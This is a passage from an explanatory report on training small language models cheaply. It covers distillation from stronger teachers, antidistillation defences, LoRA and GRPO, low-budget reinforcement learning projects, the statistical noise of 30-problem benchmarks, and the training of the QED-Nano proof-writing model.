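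They also found an exception, which matters more for small teams than the main result. Starting from ten questions about facts in Wikipedia, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones with answers, and fine-tuned LLaMA on those alone. Accuracy on the factual benchmark rose sharply, close to ChatGPT's. Part of this gain may come from the format of the answers. The benchmark counts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, so a model that learns to reply in two words instead of a paragraph will score higher even if it has learned no new facts. The 6,000 questions also cannot contain most of the facts in the test, so LLaMA had probably learned many of the answers before fine-tuning and then learned how to give them.

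So the memo was wrong about general ability, at least for 2023 models, but the experiment gives no reason to think it was wrong about single tasks.

### Students of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 together with several smaller models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples of R1's output, most of them with full reasoning traces. It did not train the smaller models with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI gives these scores for the ones based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on AIME, an American competition exam, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

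| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much accuracy a smaller student loses depends on the test. Going from 32 billion parameters to 7 billion lowers the score by 1.5 points on MATH, 13 on GPQA and 17 on AIME. A team that looked only at MATH would conclude that a 7-billion-parameter model nearly equals R1. GPQA's science questions require a lot of factual knowledge, which takes up space in a model, and AIME problems require longer chains of correct steps.

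The students differ in more than size. Only the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students started from Qwen models with extra mathematical training, so the table probably understates how much worse a small general model would do in mathematics. One year's AIME also has only 30 problems, so the three-point gap between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students doesn't mean much.

These results differ sharply from those of 2023, when training on 150 million tokens of imitation data did not improve problem solving. Three things had changed. Qwen2.5 was a far better starting model than LLaMA, and Gudibande and colleagues had identified the starting model as the bottleneck. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens. The students were also now trained on the teacher's reasoning steps, in subjects where solving a problem consists mostly of working through those steps.

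### A thousand examples

Two experiments from early 2025 suggest that the amount of data was the least important of the three. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) selected 1,000 of 59,000 collected questions for quality, difficulty and variety, and used reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 26.7 to 50 per cent. The score reached 56.7 per cent when the researchers made the model keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same starting model on 817 examples and reached 57.1 per cent on the same test.

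*s1* also tested how much the selection of questions mattered. Training on a thousand random questions gave a score of 36.7 per cent on a 30-problem exam, and training on all 59,000 gave 53.3 per cent. The model trained on the full set solved one more problem than the model trained on the selected thousand, which solved four more than the model trained on the random thousand. Neither difference is reliable, but there is no sign that the 58,000 extra examples helped much.

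Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) went about the choice of data more thoroughly in *OpenThoughts*, with more than 1,000 controlled experiments, mostly on students of 7 billion parameters. Several of their results go against intuition:

- Taking questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing many.
- Having the teacher answer the same question up to 16 times was a good way to enlarge the set.
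- Removing examples with wrong answers made no significant difference.
- QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests.

A 7-billion-parameter student trained on the final set of 1.2 million examples scored 53 per cent on AIME 2025, about 15 points above DeepSeek's own student of the same size. Unlike in *s1*, adding more data kept improving the results.

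### Taught or drawn out?

Ye and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5 already has the knowledge for competition mathematics from pre-training, and that a thousand worked solutions show it how to use that knowledge at length. It would be surprising if the model learned the mathematics from the solutions themselves, which come to a few million tokens, when it had already trained on trillions.

Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size with weaker pre-training, reached only about 10 per cent on AIME after fine-tuning on the same examples. This is the best evidence from these experiments that the skill comes from pre-training, because if the examples carried it, the older model should have gained nearly as much as the newer one. The finding that wrong answers do no harm supports the same conclusion, since a student model can learn to check its work from a trace that ends in a mistake.

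This explanation has limits. A 7-billion-parameter student did better with 1.2 million examples than with smaller sets, which suggests that smaller models learn something from the traces, or at least need far more practice. A thousand mathematical traces also won't teach a model medical facts that were missing from its training data. It seems most likely that small sets draw out a skill that a strong starting model nearly has, and that larger sets also teach new skills, especially when the student is small. A team that can match the frontier with 800 examples therefore owes most of its result to whoever pre-trained the model.

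### Traces, summaries and answers

Companies know that reasoning traces help imitators, and several closed models now show only a summary of their reasoning, but accusations of large-scale copying continue. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) examined how much each kind of output helps an imitator. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on the outputs of three commercial models and tested it on school word problems (GSM8K) and on MATH.

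| Training examples | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The student model learned less from summaries than from full traces, but still a fair amount, and it generally learned the least from bare answers. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes copying harder but does not prevent it.

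Allouah and colleagues call the gains from traces dramatic, which is true for the word problems but not for MATH. There, the student scored 11 per cent when trained on answers alone, and traces added between one and five points. The untuned model's 0.8 per cent on school word problems also understates what a model of this size can do, since Meta reported about 78 per cent on GSM8K for its own post-trained version. The untuned model most likely failed to produce a worked solution in the expected form, so much of the 50-point gain is another case of drawing out an ability rather than creating it.

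The choice of teacher hardly mattered. In their main experiment, Allouah and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, and Llama-3.2-3B reached about 57 per cent on GSM8K and 15 per cent on MATH. These scores are about as high as its best results with commercial teachers. With a student this small, a team gains little by distilling from a closed model instead of a free one.

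The main experiment was about defences. Antidistillation sampling changes which tokens a teacher picks, so that its text becomes less useful for training while most of its answers stay correct. On GSM8K it lowered the teacher's accuracy from 87 to 82 per cent and the student's from 57 to 34. But that student treated all examples alike. Allouah and colleagues then gave each example $i$ a weight

$$w_i \propto e^{\eta v_i}$$

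where $v_i$ estimates how much a training step on that example would lower the student's loss on held-out problems, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the weights favour useful examples. The defended text included traces that broke down into one word repeated over and over, and these got almost no weight. The student recovered to 52 per cent. Simply deleting traces with obvious garbage helped much less.

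Another defence, which rewrites the traces before release, had reportedly cut a student model's accuracy from 57.7 to 8.6 per cent. Allouah and colleagues found in the published data that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2. The defence worked by deleting the reasoning, so users lose it too.

### Advice instead of training

If a student model often has the skill already, telling it what to do might be enough. *Artifact Distillation* (Ozdayi and Wadhwa, 2026) tested this without changing any weights. Claude Opus 4.5 solved practice problems and wrote down its methods as short notes, each with a line stating when it applies. When it got a problem wrong, it saw the correct answer and wrote new notes. A weaker model then read a problem and the lines stating when each note applies, chose the notes that seemed relevant, and used them to solve the problem.

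Ozdayi and Wadhwa tested this on four tasks, with 119 test problems in all and five runs of each. The scores below are percentages, and the weaker model is Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Task | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 with notes | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting pieces of cut shapes | 58.7 | 70.7 | 64.7 | 82.0 |
| Matching columns of two tables | 49.8 | 67.5 | 69.8 | 79.7 |
| Sorting words into hidden groups | 67.6 | 66.6 | 87.7 | 91.6 |
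| Competition mathematics | 55.9 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 94.5 |

Haiku with notes beat Sonnet, a larger model, on cut shapes at 60 per cent of Sonnet's running cost, and came close to it on tables at 89 per cent. These figures exclude the cost of writing the notes. The notes had no effect on the other two tasks, even though one of them, mathematics, had the widest gap between teacher and student.

The transcripts suggest that the notes helped when they applied to many problems and named a step that Haiku was leaving out. On cut shapes, Haiku traced the outline of each piece in 23 per cent of its answers without the notes and in 46 per cent with them, so it could already do this but usually skipped it. In the word puzzles, the most popular note recommended a check that Haiku already made in 87 per cent of its answers. In mathematics, the notes described techniques that few other problems needed, and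 Haiku did not use any in three-quarters of the runs.

The notes also helped Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight student from another company. Its overall score rose from 73 to 80 per cent, though nearly all of the gain came from matching tables, where it went from 41 to 67. All the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. With it on, they might have produced some of the missing steps without any notes.

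When Opus tidied the notes, it removed 30 per cent of them, mostly as duplicates, and Haiku's average gain fell from 7 points to 4. The deleted duplicates more often contained a concrete example, which a weaker model may need.

### When a stronger teacher is worse

Busbridge and colleagues ran the largest of these controlled studies. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, with distillation by matching probabilities. Their scaling law predicts the loss $L_S$ of a student with $N_S$ parameters after $D_S$ tokens of distillation:

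$$L_S = L_T + G\,R^{\gamma}$$

$L_T$ is the teacher's own loss, and the second term measures how badly the student imitates the teacher. The factor

$$R = A\,N_S^{-\alpha} + B\,D_S^{-\beta}$$

shrinks as the student gets more parameters or more data. The factor

$$G = L_T^{-c_0}\,\bigl[\,1+\bigl(L_T/(d_1\tilde L_S)\bigr)^{1/f_1}\,\bigr]^{-c_1 f_1}$$

depends on how good the teacher is, both in itself and compared with $\tilde L_S$, the loss that the same student would reach on the same amount of ordinary text with no teacher. The other letters are constants fitted to 697 training runs. The teacher's size and training data matter only through $L_T$, so two teachers with equal losses are equally good.

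A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second, because its predictions are harder to imitate. Which effect wins depends on the student. Here is what the fitted formula gives for a student with 198 million parameters, the lower number being better:

| Teacher | 4 billion tokens | 512 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 2.79 | 2.44 |
| Weak (loss 2.4) | 2.64 | 2.46 |
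| Middling (loss 2.2) | 2.58 | 2.42 |
| Strong (loss 2.0) | 2.54 | 2.45 |

With little data, all of these teachers help the student a lot, and the strongest helps most. With 512 billion tokens, the strongest teacher produces a worse student than the mid-strength one does, and a slightly worse student than training without a teacher. The differences in the last column are hardly larger than the formula's error of about 1 per cent, but Busbridge and colleagues also saw better teachers produce worse students in actual training runs. They call this the capacity gap. It depends on how well the teacher and student can learn, which is only partly a matter of their difference in size.

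Given enough data, distillation never outperforms ordinary training. It helps when data or computation for the student is limited and the teacher already exists. A small team almost always meets both conditions, because its budget is modest and someone else has already trained the teacher. A developer that must first train a teacher for just one student gets better results by putting all its resources into the student. However, the law describes loss on web text during pre-training, not scores on tasks, so it is not a suitable basis for choosing a teacher for fine-tuning on proofs.

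Experiments in post-training do show something similar, as when QwQ-32B taught better than R1. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied the cause in on-policy distillation, which Alibaba and Zhipu both use to train their models. They trained the same student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately with two teachers that had similar scores. The student learned more from the teacher whose most likely next tokens overlapped more with its own at the start. The overlap with the other teacher reached the same level later in training, but the student trained by that teacher never caught up.

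A second experiment kept the overlap high and varied the teacher's training. DeepSeek had trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same R1 outputs. The smaller model learned very little from the larger one, even though the larger one scored much higher. After further reinforcement learning, the larger model became a much better teacher for the same student.

Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled its earlier version back into it. The improvement vanished, as one might expect. The oddest result came when they used the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher. It scored slightly higher than the student, yet the student got worse by almost exactly the same amount as before. A team that chose this teacher for its higher leaderboard score would have lost the gains from reinforcement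 learning.

Li and colleagues fixed some failing pairs by fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers before starting on-policy distillation. The fine-tuning brings the two models' likely tokens closer together. They had less success with long outputs. The teacher's token rewards become less reliable further into the student's text, and training tends to go wrong at the late tokens first. This is a problem for distilling long proofs or hours of work on a codebase.

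## Controlled experiments on reinforcement learning and low-cost fine-tuning

Unlike distillation, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't need a stronger model to learn from, only problems and a way to check the answers. Two techniques have made it affordable for small teams. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes one of the large networks that reinforcement learning used to need, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole model.

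### How GRPO works

A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from an attempt by comparing its score with the usual score for that problem. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, the value model, to predict the usual score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO, replaced this network with the average score of several attempts at the same problem. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this reduces the copies of the model held in memory from three to two.

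GRPO repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers, $o_1, \ldots, o_G$, to a question $q$.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each answer its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

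4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only one were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

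For each token in answer $i$, the full objective, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) writes it, contains the term

$$\min\bigl(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\bigr)$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that the model now gives to the token, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. Training raises the average of this term, taken first over the tokens of each answer, then over the group and over all questions. The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, which prevents one batch of answers from changing the model too much. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a correct answer that started at 50 per cent gets no further push once it reaches 60 per cent. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but Qu and colleagues left it out when they trained QED-Nano.

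Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO also rewards a mistaken step in an answer that turns out right. A more serious limitation is that the model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all wrong or all right, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, all eight answers will be wrong in 92 per cent of groups. Qu and colleagues therefore removed problems that the starting model never solved or solved at least 70 per cent of the time, and used groups of 16. Only 2 to 3 per cent of the remaining problems then produced no correct answers.

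### LoRA and QLoRA

Training all of a model's weights takes much more memory than running it, because the computer also has to store each weight's gradient (the direction in which to change it) and two running averages of past gradients. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant and $r$, the rank, is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. A $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together have $16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$, or 1/128 as many. $B$ starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model.

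QLoRA saves more memory by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. The table gives rough memory figures for the example matrix, using the common assumption of 16 bytes for each weight being trained. The figures leave out the intermediate results of the computation, which also take up memory.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | QLoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in training | 16.8 million | 131,072 | 131,072 |
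| Memory for frozen weights | none | 34 MB | 8 MB |
| Total memory | 268 MB | 36 MB | 10 MB |

*LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, at ranks from 1 to 512. In supervised fine-tuning, LoRA learned as quickly as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss, as long as the adapter (the added matrices) was large enough for the dataset. When the adapter was too small, learning slowed down.

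A team also has to get several settings right. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and LoRA handled large batches less well. The adapters' location mattered more than their size. Many earlier users had added them only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. Adapters with 0.25 billion weights in those layers did worse than adapters with 0.24 billion in the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters.

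In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines had expected this, because a reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so its rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million weights, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, which would give the adapter room for about 6 million bits.

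The same arithmetic suggests that LoRA would lack the capacity for distillation on very large datasets. Text carries up to about 1 bit per token, so the thousand traces in *s1* contain at most a few million bits, while the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distil R1 could contain 4 billion. Even a rank-256 adapter on every layer of the Llama model can store only about 1.4 billion bits. The dataset figures are upper limits on the capacity needed, because a student model can learn a skill without memorising every example.

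LoRA saves less computation than memory. Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the operations of full fine-tuning on the same text, because it does not calculate how to change $W$. LoRA does not reduce the computation needed to generate the attempts, which is a large part of the work in reinforcement learning.

mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, an independent replication on Qwen3-4B, also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in both kinds of training when data was limited. But neither project shows that the match holds for very long reasoning. Thinking Machines capped answers at 8,192 tokens in its largest reinforcement learning experiment, and QED-Nano trained with up to 50,000. Its claim that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, is a prediction.

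### What a few thousand dollars buys

Four projects show what teams have achieved with small models and reinforcement learning since January 2025.

| Model | Starting model | Hardware | Stated cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5, 3B | 2 GPUs | $30 | Learned a number game |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1's 1.5B student | 3,800 A100-hours | $4,500 | AIME 2024: 28.8% to 43.1% |
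| VibeThinker-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 3,900 H800-hours | $7,800 | AIME 2025: 4.3% to 74.4% |
| VibeThinker-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Not stated | Not stated | AIME 2026: 94.3% |

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) released *TinyZero*, code for training a model to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They reported that the model learned to check its own work and search for solutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*. TinyZero showed that almost anyone could try this kind of training, but results on one game don't show whether it can produce a model that matches a frontier model.

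DeepScaleR is the cleanest test of what reinforcement learning adds. Its starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning traces, and Luo, Tan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train it on about 40,000 competition problems with known answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME exam rose by 14 points, to above the 40 per cent scored by OpenAI's o1-preview. They estimate that following DeepSeek's training recipe would have taken at least 70,000 A100-hours, even for this small model. They avoided most of that computation by limiting answers to about 8,000 tokens at first, then 16,000, then 24,000. The model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, lists 8 chips for the early stage and 32 for the later ones.

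VibeThinker comes from Sina Weibo, a large Chinese social media company, so only its budget is that of a small team. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. During this stage they kept the versions that solved the most problems in several attempts, rather than those that did best in one, and averaged their weights. They then used GRPO with one change, which was to multiply all the advantages in a group by

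$$w = e^{-\lambda D}, \qquad D = p\log\frac{p}{0.5} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{0.5}$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. Problems that the model solves half the time get full weight. With $\lambda = 1$, a group with two correct answers out of eight gets a weight of 0.88, and a group with one gets 0.73.

VibeThinker-1.5B scored 74.4 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 70.0 for DeepSeek-R1, which is over 400 times larger. But R1 was ten months old when VibeThinker was released, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 94.6 on the same exam. The $7,800 covers computation for the two training stages at $2 per chip-hour, but not making the training examples. The published scores don't show how much of the 70-point gain came from the worked solutions and how much from reinforcement learning.

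*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) presents the strongest successor so far, a 3-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues trained it on several solutions per problem from unnamed "strong teacher models", then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science in turn. To combine the skills, they collected correct solutions from each stage and fine-tuned a single model on them. Starting with short answers had saved computation for DeepScaleR and the first VibeThinker, but it damaged the new model's long reasoning, so they allowed 64,000 tokens from the beginning.

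They also tested the model with a scaffold for mathematics and science. The model makes 32 attempts at a problem, picks out five key claims from each and tries to refute them. Each attempt's answer gets a vote weighted by the share of its claims that survived, raised to the fifth power. If four of five survive, the vote counts for only $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$.

| Test | VibeThinker-3B | With scaffold | Gemini 3 Pro |
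|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 96.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 97.1 | 91.7 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 95.4 | 97.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (mathematics) | 76.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2 | – | 87.4 |
| OJBench (programming) | 38.6 | – | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 70.2 | 72.9 | 91.9 |

Xu and colleagues describe the model as "matching or exceeding" much larger ones, including Gemini 3 Pro. Without the scaffold, it beats Gemini 3 Pro on only one of these seven tests. It still comes remarkably close in competition mathematics for such a small model.

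Their explanation is that reasoning can be compressed into a small model, while knowledge needs many parameters. This fits the 22-point gap on GPQA and the knapsack account of a model with limited capacity. It doesn't explain the 20-point gap on OJBench, a set of hard programming problems with automatic tests, because their theory predicts that a small model should do well on that kind of task.

### New abilities or better odds?

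Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the starting models overtook them on every benchmark. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

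A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Before training, a model solves problem A in 5 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, it solves A in 80 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 3.5 to 40 per cent, but pass@128 falls from 96 to 50 per cent, because the starting model nearly always solves both problems within 128 attempts, while the trained model solves only A.

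Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but that the model also loses the ability to find a few others. As further evidence, they report that the starting models already assigned a reasonable probability to the trained models' reasoning. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, let models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

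This method is vulnerable to lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64 per cent chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To guard against this, Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind rare successes by hand. The starting model had produced at least one sound solution for five of the six hard AIME 2024 problems they could judge. This is reassuring, but six problems is a small sample. The programming results are harder to dismiss, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

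Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that the limit lies in the usual training method rather than in reinforcement learning itself. A problem that the model never solves produces groups with zero advantage, so GRPO cannot learn from the very problems that would extend the model's abilities. They deal with this in three steps, which they carry out three times:

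1. The model makes 256 attempts at each problem, to find out which ones it can barely solve or not solve at all.
2. A stronger model writes solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and the model trains on them.
3. GRPO continues on a range of problems that includes the hard ones.

Across five starting models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Cai and colleagues therefore confirm the finding they set out to overcome. Their remedy includes a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already said could add new abilities. The new finding is that very few examples from a teacher may be enough.

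Longer training is another possible remedy. Cai and colleagues cite research in which prolonged, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the set of problems a model could solve. They also cite work that reaches more favourable conclusions by judging the reasoning as well as the final answer. It seems plausible that longer training would help, since a model that gets better at moderately hard problems may occasionally begin to solve harder ones, and GRPO can learn from those successes. Yue and colleagues themselves call for longer training and better exploration.

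Who is right may not matter much to a team that wants to match a frontier model on one task. A user who asks for one answer benefits when training raises the share of attempts that reach a solution from 5 to 80 per cent. The dispute matters more for choosing the starting model, because ordinary reinforcement learning is unlikely to help a model that never solves the problems. Before paying for training, a team can check whether a model ever solves them by sampling a few hundred attempts per problem.

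### Random rewards and leaked tests

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model, such as a useful behaviour that the training happened to strengthen.

Wrong rewards may also seem to work because the model has memorized the test problems. Xu and colleagues describe two studies from 2025 that disagree about this. One argued that Qwen2.5-7B had been trained on the problems in MATH-500, a widely used selection of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and that this could explain the effect. The other argued that leaked problems were not the main cause, and that even a poor signal can bring out an ability if the model is already strong at the task.

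Xu and colleagues side with the second study. Alibaba released the team's starting model in September 2024, before AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 took place, so it cannot have trained on those problems. This is a good argument about the starting model, but it doesn't cover the examples that Weibo added in 2025. To filter those examples, Weibo only checked for runs of ten words shared with a test problem.

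The dates matter more for DeepScaleR because its headline score comes from an exam that predates Qwen2.5's release. It beats its starting model by about 14 points on that exam, but by 9 points on AIME 2025 in Weibo's figures. Leaked problems or chance could explain the difference.

The evidence for VibeThinker-3B is stronger. Xu and colleagues tested it on eight programming contests held on the website LeetCode between 25 April and 31 May 2026. It made four attempts at each of 32 problems, and 123 of the 128 programs passed all the hidden tests. Gemini 3 Flash had 124 passes, GPT-5.2 had 122 and GPT-5.3-Codex had all 128. Leaked problems are unlikely to explain VibeThinker-3B's score, because the contests took place shortly before its release. But so many models scored close to the maximum that the contests were too easy to show whether VibeThinker-3B is as good as the best of them, and its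 OJBench score suggests that it isn't.

Experiments that measure what reinforcement learning itself contributes should include a random-reward run for comparison and a second model family. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main experiments because the pre-training data for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 is known to improve their mathematics, which makes it harder to see what later training adds.

### How little thirty problems can show

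Many of the scores in this field come from a single year's AIME, which has 30 problems. If a model solves 43 per cent of them with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.43 \times 0.57/30}$, or 9 percentage points. DeepScaleR's lead over o1-preview was 3.1 points, less than one problem. An evaluator would need about 2,200 problems for a 3-point difference to be twice its standard error, assuming both models solve about half of them and their results are independent.

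*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) audited published results and examined how much scores change with the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, and how this affects tests with few problems. If a team reports only one run, a high score may be mostly due to a lucky seed.

Teams can reduce this noise by averaging over many runs. Luo and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem, and Weibo averaged 64 on AIME. Averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty about whether these 30 problems are typical. Suppose a model always solves ten of them, never solves another ten, and solves each of the remaining ten half the time. Repeating the test with new seeds gives a standard error of 5.3 points for single runs and 0.7 points for averages over 64. For a new set of 30 problems of the same kind, the standard error is 7.5 points even with 64 attempts at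 each. Testing two models on the same problems reduces this uncertainty when comparing them, because a hard set lowers both scores, but only to the extent that the same problems are hard for both.

Differences in how evaluators run a test can be larger than any of the effects above. Epoch AI reports a GPQA score of 33.8 per cent for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, while Weibo's table lists 15.9 per cent for the same model. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. A model that scores well below that is probably failing to give its answer in the expected form. Weibo's own starting model scored 16.4 per cent in its table, and Xu and colleagues present the rise to 46.7 per cent after training as a gain in professional knowledge. Part of that rise more likely came from the model learning to answer in the expected form.

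## A worked case: a 4-billion-parameter model that writes Olympiad proofs

The reinforcement learning runs described so far used problems with a short final answer or a set of tests, which a program can check. A proof in ordinary prose has neither, and two correct proofs of the same theorem may have almost no sentences in common, while a wrong one may fail at a single step. Qu and colleagues therefore used a language model to grade the proofs when training QED-Nano, and combined this with distillation and a scaffold. They also released the model, data and code, so outsiders can follow the whole process.

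### Problems and marking schemes

The team started from two public collections, one of problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums, where competition students discuss solutions, and one of official solutions from national and international contests. They removed trivial and purely computational problems, as well as those with pictures, since the model reads only text. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, then flagged doubtful problem statements and solutions with large gaps. To keep test problems out of the training data, the team dropped everything from 2025 contests and searched for near-copies of the benchmark problems. About 5,000 problems remained.

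Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, worth 0 to 7 points as at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In one of the problems, $c$ is a fixed natural number and a sequence starts at $a_1 = 1$ and continues with

$$a_{n+1} = d(a_n) + c$$

where $d(m)$ is the number of divisors of $m$. The task is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats. The scheme gives 1 point for a suitable bound on $d(m)$, 4 points for showing that the sequence stays below some limit, and 2 points for concluding that a value must recur and that everything after it then recurs too. A proof that simply assumes the limit gets nothing for saying that the sequence repeats.

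With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. Rewards based on such a scheme, called rubric-based rewards, ease this problem. Suppose none of 16 attempts is a complete proof, but four get 3 points and the rest get 0. If the reward were 1 for a complete proof and 0 otherwise, every advantage would be zero. With the points as rewards, the four better attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, so the model learns from partial progress.

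### The teacher and its proofs

The example proofs came from DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model that DeepSeek built around a verifier (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The verifier is a model that reads a proof, lists its mistakes and scores it 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs, and reinforcement learning rewarded the verifier for scores close to theirs. But the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while listing mistakes that weren't there. So the mathematicians also marked the verifier's reports, and DeepSeek trained another model on those marks to check whether the reported mistakes were real.

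The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. As long as the output has the right format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof, and $R_Z$ is high if the self-assessment agrees with the verifier and names real mistakes. A worthless proof that the model presents as perfect earns 0. The same proof with an honest account of its flaws earns 0.24, and a correct proof with a correct assessment earns 1.

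All this took expert labour that a small team could hardly afford, but anyone can download the result. Qu and colleagues had DeepSeekMath-V2 write several proofs per problem and collected 7,500 proofs of 4,300 problems. They kept incorrect proofs because these might still contain useful information about how to write a proof. This was a sensible guess, since Guha and colleagues had found that removing wrong answers made no significant difference.

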